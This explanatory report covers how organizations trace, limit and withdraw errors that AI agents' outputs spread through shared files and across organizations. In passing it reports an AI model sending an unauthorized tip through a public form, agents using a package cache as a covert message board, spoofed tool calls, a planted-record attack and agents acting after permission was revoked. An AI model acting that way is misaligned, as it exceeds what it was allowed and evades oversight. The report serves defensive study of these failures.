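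Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed them, just under 2 percent. Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. A person reading one transcript a minute would need more than 75 working years to review 9.2 million, so Anthropic had little choice but to use a model. However, models tend to miss mistakes that similar models make.

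The scan found all four known incidents again, but that is only weak evidence that it misses few incidents. A scan that misses 30 percent of incidents would still catch all four about a quarter of the time, since 0.7⁴ is 0.24. The 9.2 million flagged transcripts can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate, because the first pass looked for internet access and most of that access was presumably harmless.

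A scan for break-ins could also easily miss a polite message on a public form. So could the classifier described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. It looks for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly obtain internet access. The Haiku exercise required internet access, so a detector of this kind would probably have let the tip through.

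### Artifacts without a history

A sales total looks the same whether its author checked it or guessed. A provenance label is meant to fix this by recording who or what made an artifact, from which inputs and on what evidence. But the label itself can be useless. Azarang became interested in the subject because a pipeline had approved a release even though the field identifying what had been tested was empty in all 14 evidence records, and none of the pipeline's own checks detected the problem.

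For code, Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose attaching a record of the agent's sessions to each change. They work at JFrog, which makes the Artifactory package store that OpenAI's agents turned into a message board. Their method has five steps:

1. While an agent works, software connected to it writes a log of the session. The log includes the prompts, the model's reasoning, the tool calls and their results, and the name and version of the surrounding software.
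2. Once somebody commits the change, the software uploads the logs of every session that edited the code.
3. It creates a statement about the commit. The statement names the accountable owner and can list any reviewers, the tools and the guidelines the agent received. It cites each log with a fingerprint, a short code computed from the log's contents that changes if anyone edits the log.
4. It signs the statement cryptographically, so that later edits to the statement are detectable.
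5. Before the code goes live, an automated gate looks for a valid statement and refuses the release if there isn't one.

This would have helped with the furniture company's order program. Someone investigating the missing halves of split deliveries could trace version 2.4 to the commit, and the commit to the session in which the agent raised the test limit. The log would show that the agent never opened anything about split deliveries, which can't be seen from the edited lines alone. The record would not list the commission calculator or the tax program, because it covers how the change was made and not what used it.

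A valid signature shows that a known signer produced the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but, as Kainan and Hershman point out, it does not show that the statement is complete or true. Somebody can also delete the whole record, so the gate has to treat a missing record as a failure. The gate can compare fields, such as whether the model is on an approved list, but this cannot establish whether the code meets a written requirement. The paper describes the system's parts but does not report on them in operation, so there are no figures yet for how much the system would catch or cost.

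A log of inputs shows which files an agent opened but not which of them changed its output. Files often influence the output without leaving any repeated text that an investigator could search for.

The label also has to identify the agent's exact setup, and current platforms do this imprecisely. Azarang found that 16 of 27 platforms for running models and agents keep numbered versions of an agent's setup by default, but the setup can change while the number stays the same. On Google's Vertex AI, a numbered revision stores the addresses of files, not their contents. On Vercel, a team can change which model answers without creating a new version, so two sales summaries labeled "version 7" could come from different models.

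### Who should write the label

The easiest way to get a label is to ask the agent for one, but the label can repeat the agent's mistakes. If the agent misread an order list, its label will contain the same misreading. It may also write "checked against the order lists" without having checked, because labels usually contain such a phrase. If a malicious web page has taken control of the agent, the label is no more trustworthy than the output. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of the Hugging Face incident that found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

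Akidau and colleagues argue that labels and logs should travel through channels that the agent can neither read nor write. In their trading example, an agent requests a client's holdings without specifying the client. A gateway adds the client's identity from the agent's login credentials and records the request. A confused agent therefore can't request the wrong client's portfolio or leave its request out of the log.

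The storage system could record that the sales agent saved the sales summary at 9:02, after opening two order lists, but not whether the total was right or why the agent added the lists up as it did. Only the agent can offer a reason, which may be useful even if it is unreliable. A sensible label would probably contain both the system's record and the agent's explanation, and make clear which is which.

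Moving the label outside the agent's control means trusting whoever runs the platform instead. Akidau and colleagues assume that the gateways work and that administrators set the right rules, so a badly configured gateway can still produce a false label. Their paper is a vendor's demonstration and does not report detection rates. Kainan and Hershman describe one version of the recording software that receives events from the software around the agent, and another that sits on the path of the agent's model and tool calls. Neither can record what doesn't pass through it. When a person copies the total onto a slide, the label stays with the original file.

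### Consumers nobody has listed

Labels and session logs help a reader trace an artifact back to its source. One way to find its consumers is to read the code of the programs involved and map where information could go. *AgentFlow* does this by drawing a graph of a program's agents, instructions, tools, stores and approval rules. When one agent writes to a store and another reads from it, the graph shows a path between them through the store, even if neither agent's code mentions the other.

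The paper illustrates this with a program of about 25 lines. A research agent can search the web, and an operations agent can send email, subject to approval. The program attaches a shared session store so that the two agents have a common memory. One path through the graph is:

web search → research agent → shared store → operations agent → approval → email

There is also a direct handoff between the agents, but removing it would leave the path through the store in place. The graph shows that text from a web page can end up in an outgoing email, with the approval step as the only check. Conventional code analysis could miss this because no ordinary function call passes the text between the agents.

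*AgentFlow* analyzed 5,399 open-source projects for paths by which the text in an agent's instructions could influence a sensitive tool, such as one that sends messages or runs commands. It found such paths in 238 projects. The median analysis took 14 seconds, and 95 percent took less than three minutes.

To check the results, two of the researchers read the code behind 100 of *AgentFlow*'s reports, and 73 were correct. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, the path was real but led to something less dangerous than reported, such as a restricted calculator. They also examined 100 agents that had powerful tools but that *AgentFlow* had not reported, and found nine missed risks.

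The tool misses a real risk in nine of every 100 agents it doesn't report, so the total number of misses depends on how many agents go unreported. If it reported 1,000 cases and passed over 10,000 agents, it would find 730 real risks and miss about 900 at these rates. The figures concern access to sensitive tools, so they are only a rough guide to how well the method would find unrecorded readers.

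*AgentFlow* analyzes Python programs built with any of five frameworks, one program at a time. It excludes ready-made agents such as Claude Code. The furniture company's agents are separate programs, and the forecasting agent picked its file while running, so nothing in the code connects that agent to the sales summary.

A company could still combine the maps itself by listing the stores each program can write to and the stores each can read from, then matching the two lists. But this method finds too many paths. A folder that ten programs can write to and ten others can read from produces 100 possible paths, most of which may never carry anything. An access log narrows these down by recording which files each program opened, but only after the fact and only for reads inside the company.

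### Comparing what organizations declare with what they do

Many companies already have some record of who uses what, but it may be wrong, and asking the staff won't help if they believe the record. Azarang faced a similar problem with software releases and devised a way to check declarations without asking anyone. The method reads a project's configuration to see what safeguards it declares, then reads its published releases for evidence that the safeguards operated. It grades both on the same scale:

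| Level | What a release requires |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Approval by an authorized person |
| 2 | A passed automated check |
| 3 | A passed check whose result is tied to a fingerprint of the exact file |
| 4 | Level 3, plus an approval tied to the same fingerprint |

Azarang applied this to 30 public GitHub projects. Fifteen were chosen because they had adopted tools for signing their releases, and all 15 declared level 3. Five reached it and two fell one level short. Azarang could not judge the other eight, mostly because their release pages contained only source code. The signatures cover the built programs, which were in separate public registries that Azarang did not examine. The remaining 15 projects were included for comparison, and one of them published better evidence than it had promised.

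These results come from a small sample and involve a good deal of judgment. Two separate rounds of grading, both done with the help of language models, agreed on the actual level for only 19 of the 30 projects, although both identified the same five full successes. After the grading, Azarang also added a rule that moved nine projects from a definite level to "undetermined".

The same kind of comparison could reveal undeclared consumers if the furniture company checked its list of who uses the sales summary against the folder's access log. A program that is in the log but missing from the list is using an undeclared channel. A listed program that never appears in the log may have switched to another source, or it may be getting a copy from somebody else. No published study appears to have tried this with agents' files. The main limitation would be that the log doesn't record how copies are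 used. When the supplier's analysts download the summary through their old guest account, the log shows one reader, however many people and programs at the supplier then use it.

### When the records do not settle the cause

Investigators often look for a decisive step, meaning a step that would have prevented the harm if it alone had been corrected. They can fail to find one for several reasons, and better logging addresses only some of them.

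Sometimes a record is missing. Suppose the shared folder keeps only the latest version of each file, and the sales agent corrected its summary on Tuesday. The forecasting agent's log shows that it read the summary on Monday, but nobody can now tell which figure the summary contained then. Keeping old versions would prevent this in future.

In other cases the records are complete but don't show which step caused the effect. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, compare this to a blended soup, in which a diner can taste that something is off but can't identify the ingredient. Tracing the cause is harder with agents because the same input can produce different outputs. Suppose an investigator reruns the forecast 100 times with the faulty summary and gets 60 excessive orders, then reruns it 100 times with the corrected summary and gets 30. The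 fault doubled the risk, but the order that filled the warehouse might have happened anyway. If the corrected summary never leads to an excessive order when the faulty one wouldn't, the chance that the order would not have happened without the fault is (60 − 30)/60, or one half. This estimate requires the original model and inputs, and the provider may have retired the model.

There may also be no decisive step to find. Suppose five agents in a row each round the expected demand up by 5 percent, a margin that their owners consider acceptable. True demand is 1,000 chairs, and the warehouse holds 1,200:

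- With all five agents rounding up, the order is 1,000 × 1.05⁵, or 1,276 chairs.
- If any one of them stops, the order is still 1,216, which is too many.
- If any two stop, it falls to 1,158 and fits.

Perfect records would show every one of these steps but no single agent at fault, because the harm comes from the combination. Fixing any two agents would be enough, so the choice can rest on practical grounds, such as whose rounding is easiest to change.

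This is also why testing components separately misses combined effects. Each of the five agents would pass a test that allows a 5 percent error. In Neumann and Singh's survey of language model auditing, studies of a single component usually hold the others fixed. Audits of a whole application can show that something went wrong, but often not which interaction caused it.

Neumann and Singh imagine a mental health chatbot that a company provides for its employees. A user writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the user's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. A language model then writes a response to the crisis. A passing complaint has become a formal report, though each component did roughly what its makers intended. The structure of the example is realistic. The database, the classifier and the language model may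 all belong to different companies, each of which can inspect only its own part.

Testing every combination is rarely practical. Ten components with three versions each can form 59,049 combinations, and an agent that chooses its tools while running may put together one that nobody tested. Neumann and Singh suggest following data through the points where components meet, but they offer this as a direction for research, not a finished method. In the warehouse case, a simpler end-to-end test would have exposed the excess in a single run, by feeding a known demand of 1,000 chairs into the start of the chain and checking the final order. Such tests are worth doing even though they don't locate the cause. However, they require access to the whole chain, which a company lacks when the next agent belongs to someone else.

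### The privacy objection to wide logging

The logs that make tracing possible also contain a lot of private material. The session logs Kainan and Hershman want include every prompt and tool result. In an ordinary office, these could include customers' addresses, employees' unfinished drafts and a question about somebody's sick leave. Chan and colleagues note that deployers may choose not to collect inputs to protect users' privacy, and suggest collecting more data on riskier agents. This is reasonable, but it works poorly for undeclared channels. The sales summary agent would have ranked among the least risky, so its deployer would have collected little data on it.

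A log is itself an artifact and can acquire undeclared consumers. Akidau and colleagues therefore apply access rules to logs, so that an agent analyzing them sees only the ones it has permission to read. A company could also share evidence that a log exists without sharing the log. Kainan and Hershman's signed statement cites each log by its location and fingerprint, so the company could circulate the statement and restrict access to the log. A customer could then confirm that nobody had altered the statement, but would need access to the log to check that it matches the fingerprint.

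The hardest conflict is over how long to keep logs. Deleting them after 30 days would protect people's privacy fairly well, but it would also remove the evidence for slow effects, which are already the hardest to see. Anthropic told the police about the false tip 81 days after its model sent it, and the cybersecurity incident it found in August dated from January. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens, interviews and hires people for a company over a long period. A bias in its choices might become visible only years later, when someone looks at many decisions across many companies.

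Apart from any legal duty to monitor, a company could compromise by keeping full session logs briefly and a less detailed record for longer. For the shared folder, that record might show only which agent or program opened which file, and when. The company could then warn every recorded reader of the sales summary about the 200 extra chairs, but the record would not show how the mistake happened. Even file names can reveal sensitive information, for instance if a file is called "layoffs-draft".

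## Limiting where outputs go and withdrawing them

A company that can't find every reader of a file can still limit the file's effects. It can restrict where an agent writes, what passes from one agent to another, and what a program may do with what it reads, though each restriction also blocks some useful work.

Suppose the furniture company has an agent that reads suppliers' invoices and keeps the supplier records up to date. On Tuesday it opens an invoice from the timber supplier that lists two bank accounts, one for the timber and one for the haulage firm that delivered it. The agent copies the haulage firm's account number into the timber supplier's record. Every Friday evening, a payment program pays approved invoices to whatever account is in the record. Unless something prevents it, $18,000 for timber will go to the haulage firm.

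### At the source

The most direct limit is on where the agent can write. The company could let it save changes only as drafts, which an accounts clerk copies into the live records. The payment program reads only live records, so the wrong number has no effect unless the clerk approves it. But the clerk has to spend time on every change, even a new phone number, and may stop reading closely after three hundred correct drafts. The company could instead let the agent update phone numbers directly and require drafts only for bank details.

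Separate storage for each task keeps an agent's working notes away from other agents. In the Tampere experiment, it ended the accidental cooperation. In the invoice agent's case, it would stop another agent from picking up a half-checked account number from the notes, but it wouldn't protect the supplier record, which the payment program has to read. Separate storage also prevents useful sharing, so a second agent that needs the timber supplier's delivery terms has to work them out again.

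An expiry date removes a draft or note after, say, a week. This stops old material from resurfacing. In OpenAI's testing, for example, later agents found files that earlier ones had left in the package cache. Expiry doesn't help when an error made on Tuesday leads to a payment on Friday, before the draft or note expires. If confirmed bank details also expire, a supplier with a correct record goes unpaid until somebody renews the details.

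### In transit

A fixed schema is a set of fields that every handoff must include. For a change of bank details, it might require the old number, the new number, the account holder's name and the page the number came from. Software can then reject a handoff with an empty field or an impossible number. But the haulage firm's number is real, so a check of the format alone would let it through. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested automatic checks on repaired items in agents' memory and found that checking only the format had a false-pass rate of 88.6 percent, compared with 29.8 percent for checking only that the item still worked. In the timber case, the account holder's name would be the most useful field, since the payment program can compare it with the supplier's name.

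In Hsu's chains, agents passed on less slant when they sent a stance without a reason. But strict forms also leave out remarks the clerk needs to see, such as "the invoice lists two accounts", so they should have a field for doubts.

A holding period delays the first payment after a change of bank details, perhaps by two working days. It helps only if somebody uses the time to check the change, for example by calling the supplier on the number already on file. It also delays urgent payments, including those to suppliers who really have changed banks.

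The company can also narrow an agent's authority each time it delegates work. If the invoice agent starts a helper to read a scanned page, the helper might get access to that file only and no right to change records. Chen and colleagues describe a stricter version by Zhang and Zhang, in which the user's original grant sets a ceiling on authority. Authority can shrink below the ceiling as the work changes, but expanding it again requires specified evidence, and nothing the agent produces can raise the ceiling. The guarantee holds only if every action passes through the monitor that enforces it. In the timber case, narrower authority would prevent the helper from doing other damage, but the helper would still return the wrong number through a permitted route. The helper would also have to stop and ask if the invoice continued in a second file.

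### At the consumer

The payment program could refuse to use any bank number written by an agent until a person has confirmed it. The program has to enforce this itself, because Gong and colleagues found that presenting a draft to a model as unverified hardly changed how often the model followed it.

AuthMem-Bench, a test described by Chen and colleagues, measures what enforcement adds. It keeps a stored claim the same and varies whether the claim's source had the authority to justify an action. Notes in ordinary language about the source reduced prohibited actions but did not eliminate them. In one complete system, structured labels that software checked before each action lowered the rate of unauthorized actions from 16.9 percent to zero over 350 pairs of cases. The success rate on authorized tasks barely changed, from 39.7 percent to 40.0 percent. Since most authorized tasks failed either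 way, this is weak evidence of how the labels would affect authorized tasks in a system that usually completes them.

Permission can also lapse between the approval and the action. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 published security advisories for three agent products. In 12 of them, an approval did not cover what the agent actually did. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts behind it had changed, for instance after someone rewrote an approved script. The paper proposes checking permission for the exact effect in the same operation that carries it out, so that nothing can change in between.

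The check has to find a single approval that is still in force and also matches the current record. Suppose a manager approves paying the timber supplier's old account on Monday, approves the new account on Tuesday after the record changes, and withdraws the second approval on Wednesday. A program that tests the two conditions separately would find that Monday's approval is still in force and that Tuesday's matches the current record. It would then pay, although no approval in force covers the payment.

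In Santos-Grueiro's coding tests, three models fixed bugs and published the results. In twelve runs, someone silently revoked permission to publish to the live system. A service that checked only the state of the files applied all twelve changes, while one that rechecked permission applied none. In eleven of the refused cases, the agent then published to a test system for which it had separate permission. Some useful work therefore continued after the refusal, partly because the instructions named the test system as an alternative.

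Rechecking does not catch errors that depend on facts the rules omit. If the manager approved the haulage firm's number thinking it was the timber supplier's, the approval is current and matches the payment, so the payment passes the check. The check can also block a legitimate payment when the approval service is down.

### AZOWL AgentOps

Several of these limits come together in AZOWL AgentOps, a system for running a company's agents that grants permissions task by task. Hong (2026), in *AZOWL AgentOps Task-Scoped Governance for Deployed Agent Applications*, describes how it handles a task:

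1. A person or agent with permission to create work submits a task. An ordinary conversation between agents doesn't create one.
2. A central service gives the task an identifier. A runner, the program that operates an agent on a particular computer, claims the task and receives a lease, which is a claim that expires.
3. If the action needs approval, a person approves its exact details, such as the recipient and the file.
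4. Before a protected action, software checks the caller, the tool, the task, the lease and the approved details.
5. The result goes on file under the same identifier, with a receipt from the outside service where there is one.

Agents on customers' computers start with read-only access and an empty list of permitted tools. At the furniture company, approval to pay $18,000 to one account would not cover a payment to a different account.

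In 28 runs on invented cases, Hong compared parts of AZOWL with an application built on LangGraph, a widely used toolkit for agents, and configured to meet the same requirements. Both systems kept conversations from turning into tasks and rejected handoffs from agents without permission. When a delivery address changed after approval, neither sent anything. A separate grader, with access to records that the tested systems could not see, compared the effects each task should have had with those the outside service had recorded. This check was part of the experiment, and AZOWL does not perform it for its users.

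The results show that task-by-task permissions can work, but give no reason to prefer AZOWL to a carefully configured alternative. Hong ran each system once per condition, and every protected write went to a mock service. AZOWL asked for a new approval after the address changed, but Hong did not test whether the task could then finish. The only evidence from a real computer comes from reading an eight-item inventory, which two software versions failed to do before a later one succeeded.

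AZOWL's separate gate for direct commands failed one check. The gate approves categories of action, and in a test it accepted a changed target because the new target was in the approved category, though the test stopped before running the command. A company that approved "payments to suppliers" as a category would have the same problem, since the haulage firm is also a supplier.

### Permission to read and permission to influence

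The main objection to permissions is that they control access to content but not its later effects. The invoice agent had permission to read the invoice and update the record, and the payment program had permission to read the record and pay. Every access check could pass, and $18,000 would still go to the wrong firm.

Chen and colleagues respond that permission to store something should be separate from permission to let it influence a later decision. The invoice agent could save the new number as something it had read, without authorizing its use in payments. AuthMem-Bench supports this where a stored item leads directly to an action. The separation is harder to maintain once the number has passed through several steps and become a line in a summary or an agent's plan.

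Information-flow control tries to make the restriction follow the content. Each piece of data carries a label, and anything that an agent produces from it inherits the label. In *APPA* (2026), a label has two parts: the set R of people who may read the data, and a level of trust t. Combining two pieces of data keeps only the readers they have in common and the lower level of trust:

(R₁, t₁) combined with (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂))

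Suppose the purchasing, finance and legal departments may read the timber supplier's contract, which is labelled high-trust. Only purchasing and finance may read the invoice, which arrived by email and is labelled low-trust. Then only purchasing and finance may read a record that draws on both, and the record is labelled low-trust. The payment tool requires high trust, so it blocks the payment, however many summaries the number has passed through. Labels can also restrict where data goes, as in a rule from *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that allows a tool to send data out only if every recipient may read it.

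The drawback is label creep, in which labels accumulate and never become less restrictive on their own. An agent that has read one doubtful email may therefore be unable to pay anybody for the rest of its session. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how the arrangement of agents affects label creep in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They generated 1,000 tasks of 20 tool calls each, marked some calls as sensitive, and counted how many calls introduced the sensitive label or ran with it.

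Routing all messages through a central coordinator spread the label to more calls, because the coordinator picked it up and carried it into later work. With five agents and four sensitive calls, this added about 5 percentage points compared with an ideal layout. Connecting agents directly, adding agents, and concentrating the sensitive tools in a few agents each reduced the spread. But more connections mean more to monitor, since 5 agents that can all contact each other have 10 connections and 20 have 190. Even the ideal layout did not prevent label creep. The simulation involved no language models and measured the spread of labels, so it doesn't show how much real work a company would lose.

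Developers can relax labels in several ways. Some systems put untrusted text in variables that the planning model doesn't read, so the text can't affect the plan. Others allow controlled exceptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) distinguishes declassification, which permits a specified release of sensitive information, from endorsement, which treats selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. A clerk who confirms the account number by phone endorses it for payments, so the payment's safety depends on the call.

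*Sightline* (2026) instead estimates which inputs actually influenced an output and drops the labels of the rest. It removed more label creep than most of the methods compared, and a policy based on its labels let through none of the 34 tool calls that would have carried out an attack. With so few calls, the true failure rate could still be several percent. *SPA* (2026) points to a different weakness in systems with detailed rules for each tool. Their guarantees depend on people having written every rule correctly and completely.

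Labels answer much of the objection when the danger comes from a doubtful source, but they record where content came from, not whether it is true. The sales agent double-counted 200 chairs using the company's own order lists, so its total would have carried a trusted label. The company could label everything its agents write as low-trust, but then a person would have to endorse each figure before any program could act on it. Requiring endorsement only before actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments and software releases, seems more practical. Errors will then get into ordinary files, so the company needs a way to withdraw them.

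### Following the error through the company

Suppose the company had none of these limits and the payment went out on Friday. On Monday the timber supplier calls to ask for its money, and a clerk corrects the record within a minute. By then the wrong number has reached other places:

| Item | What it took from the record | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Next Friday's payment file | The account number | Stop it and rebuild it from the corrected record |
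| A note in the invoice agent's memory that the supplier has changed banks | A false conclusion | Take it out of use, then delete it |
| The cash forecast | Only the amount owed | Leave it alone |
| A supplier list sent to an outside accountant | The account number | Send a correction |
| The $18,000 payment | The account number | Ask for the money back |

Chen and colleagues argue that once an agent's output has entered shared files or organizational records, editing the agent's memory is no longer enough. They say the company has to find where the output was later used and sort those uses into what it can correct, what it can revoke and what it can only report. They also advise taking faulty items out of use and recording how they are connected before deleting anything, since deletion can destroy the evidence needed to find other faulty items.

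Several research systems automate this kind of repair inside an agent's memory. Zhao and colleagues' system follows recorded links from the faulty item to everything derived from it and immediately withdraws all of it. It then removes each item, recomputes it or has a model rewrite it. An item returns to use only if it passes a set of checks and everything it depends on has been repaired.

Six existing memory systems, none of which traces derived items in this way, left between 69.8 and 94.3 percent of affected items in use. The new system left none in use because it withdraws them all at once. However, after a correction, it restored only 45 percent of potentially repairable items in one set of tests and 33 percent in another. After a deletion, which provides no replacement information, it restored 22 and 5 percent.

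The result also depends on complete records of which items came from which, because one missing link can hide everything downstream of it. When the researchers removed 1 percent of the links, 17.7 percent of affected items stayed in use, and removing 5 percent raised that share to 61.8 percent.

### Repairing less than everything

Withdrawing every derived item is often unnecessary. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated supply-chain assistant that received 24 facts, six of them wrong, and drew conclusions from them before the corrections arrived. Only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact needed repair. But removing those outdated conclusions from memory raised the assistant's accuracy on the questions they affected from 90.7 percent to 99.6 percent.

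A conclusion can still hold after a correction if something else supports it. Suppose the company approves suppliers that have either a signed contract or a manager's exemption, and an agent finds that the timber supplier has both. If the contract turns out to be invalid, the exemption still justifies the approval. It is therefore enough to record a set of inputs that guarantees the conclusion by itself, and to review the conclusion when one of those inputs changes. Recording only inputs that would each have reversed the conclusion if changed alone doesn't work. Neither document would be recorded, because the other would still justify the approval, so nothing would prompt a review if the company later lost both.

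Chae and colleagues had a language model record only the inputs that materially supported each conclusion. In the longest chains, following these records led to about half of all the dependent conclusions but at least 95 percent of the wrong ones. Following random records with the same number of links led to only about two-thirds of the wrong ones. In a second set of tests, where each answer depended on every step before it, the model's records did little to reduce the number of conclusions to check. A payment file depends on its account numbers in the same way, so the company should rebuild the whole file.

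Keeping too much is also risky. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps any affected item with at least one sound source and redoes only the steps that the final answer needs. It produced a correct new answer in 85.3 percent of 150 test cases, compared with 77.3 percent for a method in which a language model judged what to repair. Deleting the memories the agent had retrieved fixed only 34 percent.

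But when the researchers asked the same question again using the repaired memory, 26.6 percent of the initially successful repairs failed, compared with 12.1 percent for the language-model judge. Redoing nearly every step lowered the failure rate to 7.1 percent but required about four times as many model calls. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rule about sound sources is also lenient. For example, a travel plan that sets a destination and a budget stays in use if one sound source supports the destination, even if the budget came from the faulty memory.

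A company should probably redo everything when an item can trigger payments, and accept a narrower repair for internal notes. All three methods assume that somebody has identified the faulty item and that software has recorded what each later item drew on, but undeclared channels often lack such records.

Chen and colleagues therefore recommend that a company claim recovery only for the items it found. Its report would list the places it searched, the tests it ran and the copies it could not reach. The tests should check whether the error comes back, because deleting the source is weak evidence that its influence has gone. They cite an attack called SkillJack, in which an agent turned planted records into a reusable procedure that kept working after the records were gone.

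### Telling the people and programs that used it

A useful notice would include the wrong value, the correct one, the period in which the wrong value was available, and what the recipient should do. A bare correction can cause errors if the recipient has already compensated for the fault, as the forecasting agent did when it cut every sales figure by a sixth.

Agents do not always act on notices. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which their permission changed partway through. A timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorized actions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but it prevented fewer by Qwen and Gemma. Without a notice, all five usually went ahead, even when they had a tool that would have revealed the change. Notices are therefore worth sending, but the payment program should also reject the old number on its own.

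### Copies out of reach and actions already taken

The company can delete its own copy of the supplier list, but not the accountant's. It can send a correction for outside copies and ask for confirmation. If it had sent a link to a page it controls instead of a file, it could replace the list later, although the accountant could still save a copy and would lose access if the page went down.

Withdrawal is even harder when a model has trained on the material. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, withdrawing the affected files stopped agents from reading them, but a model fine-tuned on the old data improved only from 8.7 to 12.5 on a 100-point measure of how well it suppressed the withdrawn material. Also adjusting the model's weights raised the score to 86.4, but this requires access to the model and knowledge of which training examples to target. The furniture company would have neither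 if its files had ended up in another developer's training set.

Wang and colleagues note that their method repairs only the agent's own records, and that actions that can't be undone in the outside world need another action to compensate for them. For the furniture company, this means asking the haulage firm to return the $18,000 and paying the timber supplier separately. If the haulage firm refuses, correcting the database won't recover the money.

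If the connection drops just after the program sends the second payment, the program can't tell whether the bank has paid, and trying again could pay the supplier twice. Hong tested this kind of failure with a mock service, stopping the program after a delivery but before the confirmation arrived. When the service allowed a lookup by the original identifier, both AZOWL and the LangGraph application found the receipt and did not send again. Without a lookup, both stopped and left the matter to a person.

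## Who must act when channels cross organizations

The furniture company paid $18,000 to the wrong account because of its own agent's mistake. The timber supplier noticed the mistake, but only the haulage firm could return the money. When an effect crosses organizations, often one causes it, another notices it, and a third can undo it. The people who notice an effect see only its last step and may not know whom to tell, while the people who could fix the source have no sign that anything is wrong. Sometimes the company best placed to act also has little reason to. Reid and colleagues point out that when pricing agents drift toward high prices without any agreement, their deployers usually profit and customers bear the cost.

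### One wrong number in three settings

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organization governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organizations follow shared rules that they negotiated or accepted from a platform. In open environments, agents interact without a common authority.

Suppose the furniture company has an agent that writes specification sheets. A wall shelf can hold 30 kilograms, but the agent writes 80. The company's customer service agent reads the sheet, 40 retailers' agents copy it into their listings on an online marketplace, and shopping assistants find it on the company's public website. Who can act depends on where the number has gone:

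| Task | Inside the company | On the marketplace | On the open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | The company | Each retailer for its own agents; the marketplace for what passes through it | Each deployer for its own agents |
| Limit | The company | The marketplace can hide listings | Each deployer can restrict its own agents |
| Correct | The company can fix every copy | The company fixes the sheet; retailers or the marketplace fix the listings | The company fixes its own page and can only ask others to fix theirs |
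| Notify | The company can tell every reader in its logs | The marketplace can tell every retailer | The company can publish a notice and hope that readers see it |

Inside the company, the only obstacles are its own habits. But one company may contain several organizations, because Reid and colleagues count any unit with its own authority as an organization, including a department or a team. If sales and operations keep separate logs and neither can change the other's agents, they need shared rules as much as two companies would.

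On the marketplace, no company can reverse a transaction alone. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer lowers its purchasing agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a several-day negotiation. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The seller is another company, so the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A cooling-off period would have given the buyer time to cancel.

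Shared rules can also settle what words mean. One retailer might take "maximum load" to mean the load on the whole shelf and another the load on each bracket, so a figure that is correct for one could be wrong for the other even if nobody made a mistake. To make errors traceable, Reid and colleagues suggest that each member sign the records of its own agents' actions and that a shared log link those records.

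Such arrangements already exist for some purposes. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and both banks see that an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase. It identifies the agent when it pays, but the payment record alone wouldn't show where the agent had read that the shelf holds 80 kilograms.

On the open web, the company often can't tell who its readers are. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Technical standards for giving agents verifiable identities exist, but no widely trusted body issues those identities. Secure websites once had a similar problem, which a free automated service called Let's Encrypt largely solved by issuing certificates to anyone who controls a site.

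Nobody can stop a spreading error across the whole web. An operator would need other companies' cooperation to halt activity on their platforms, and it is unclear what legal protection it would have for doing so. Reid and colleagues therefore advise deployers in open environments to have their agents treat every outside party as untrusted. This protects only the customers of deployers who follow the advice.

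### What the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, most of the provisions that bear on downstream effects cover only high-risk systems. These are systems for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, or parts of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The duties fall mainly on the provider, the organization that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A company that builds an agent for its own use can therefore be both provider and deployer.

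The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, changed several of the dates. The main provisions now stand as follows:

| Provision | What the provider must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15, for high-risk systems that keep learning after release | Reduce the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and address any such feedback loops | 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
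| Article 72, for high-risk systems | Monitor performance throughout the system's life, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 73, for high-risk systems | Report serious incidents to the authorities | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50, for systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Mark the output as machine-generated | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market by then |

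The amendments postponed the rules that define high-risk systems but did not change the dates for the monitoring and reporting duties in Articles 72 and 73. Those duties probably have little practical effect until December 2027, when the definition they depend on starts to apply. High-risk systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

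Article 72 of the EU AI Act, on post-market monitoring, comes closest to dealing with undeclared channels. Recital 155, an explanatory note in the Act's preamble, extends the analysis of interactions under that article to "other devices and software". Suppose a hiring agent rejects applicants partly because of a summary that an office agent left in a shared folder. The hiring agent's provider may have to examine that interaction, but the office agent's provider has no matching duty because writing summaries is not a high-risk use.

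The hiring agent's provider may also lack the necessary data. The folder belongs to the deployer, and Article 72 provides only that deployers "may" supply data for monitoring. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, so providers could have just three months to work out which interactions count as relevant.

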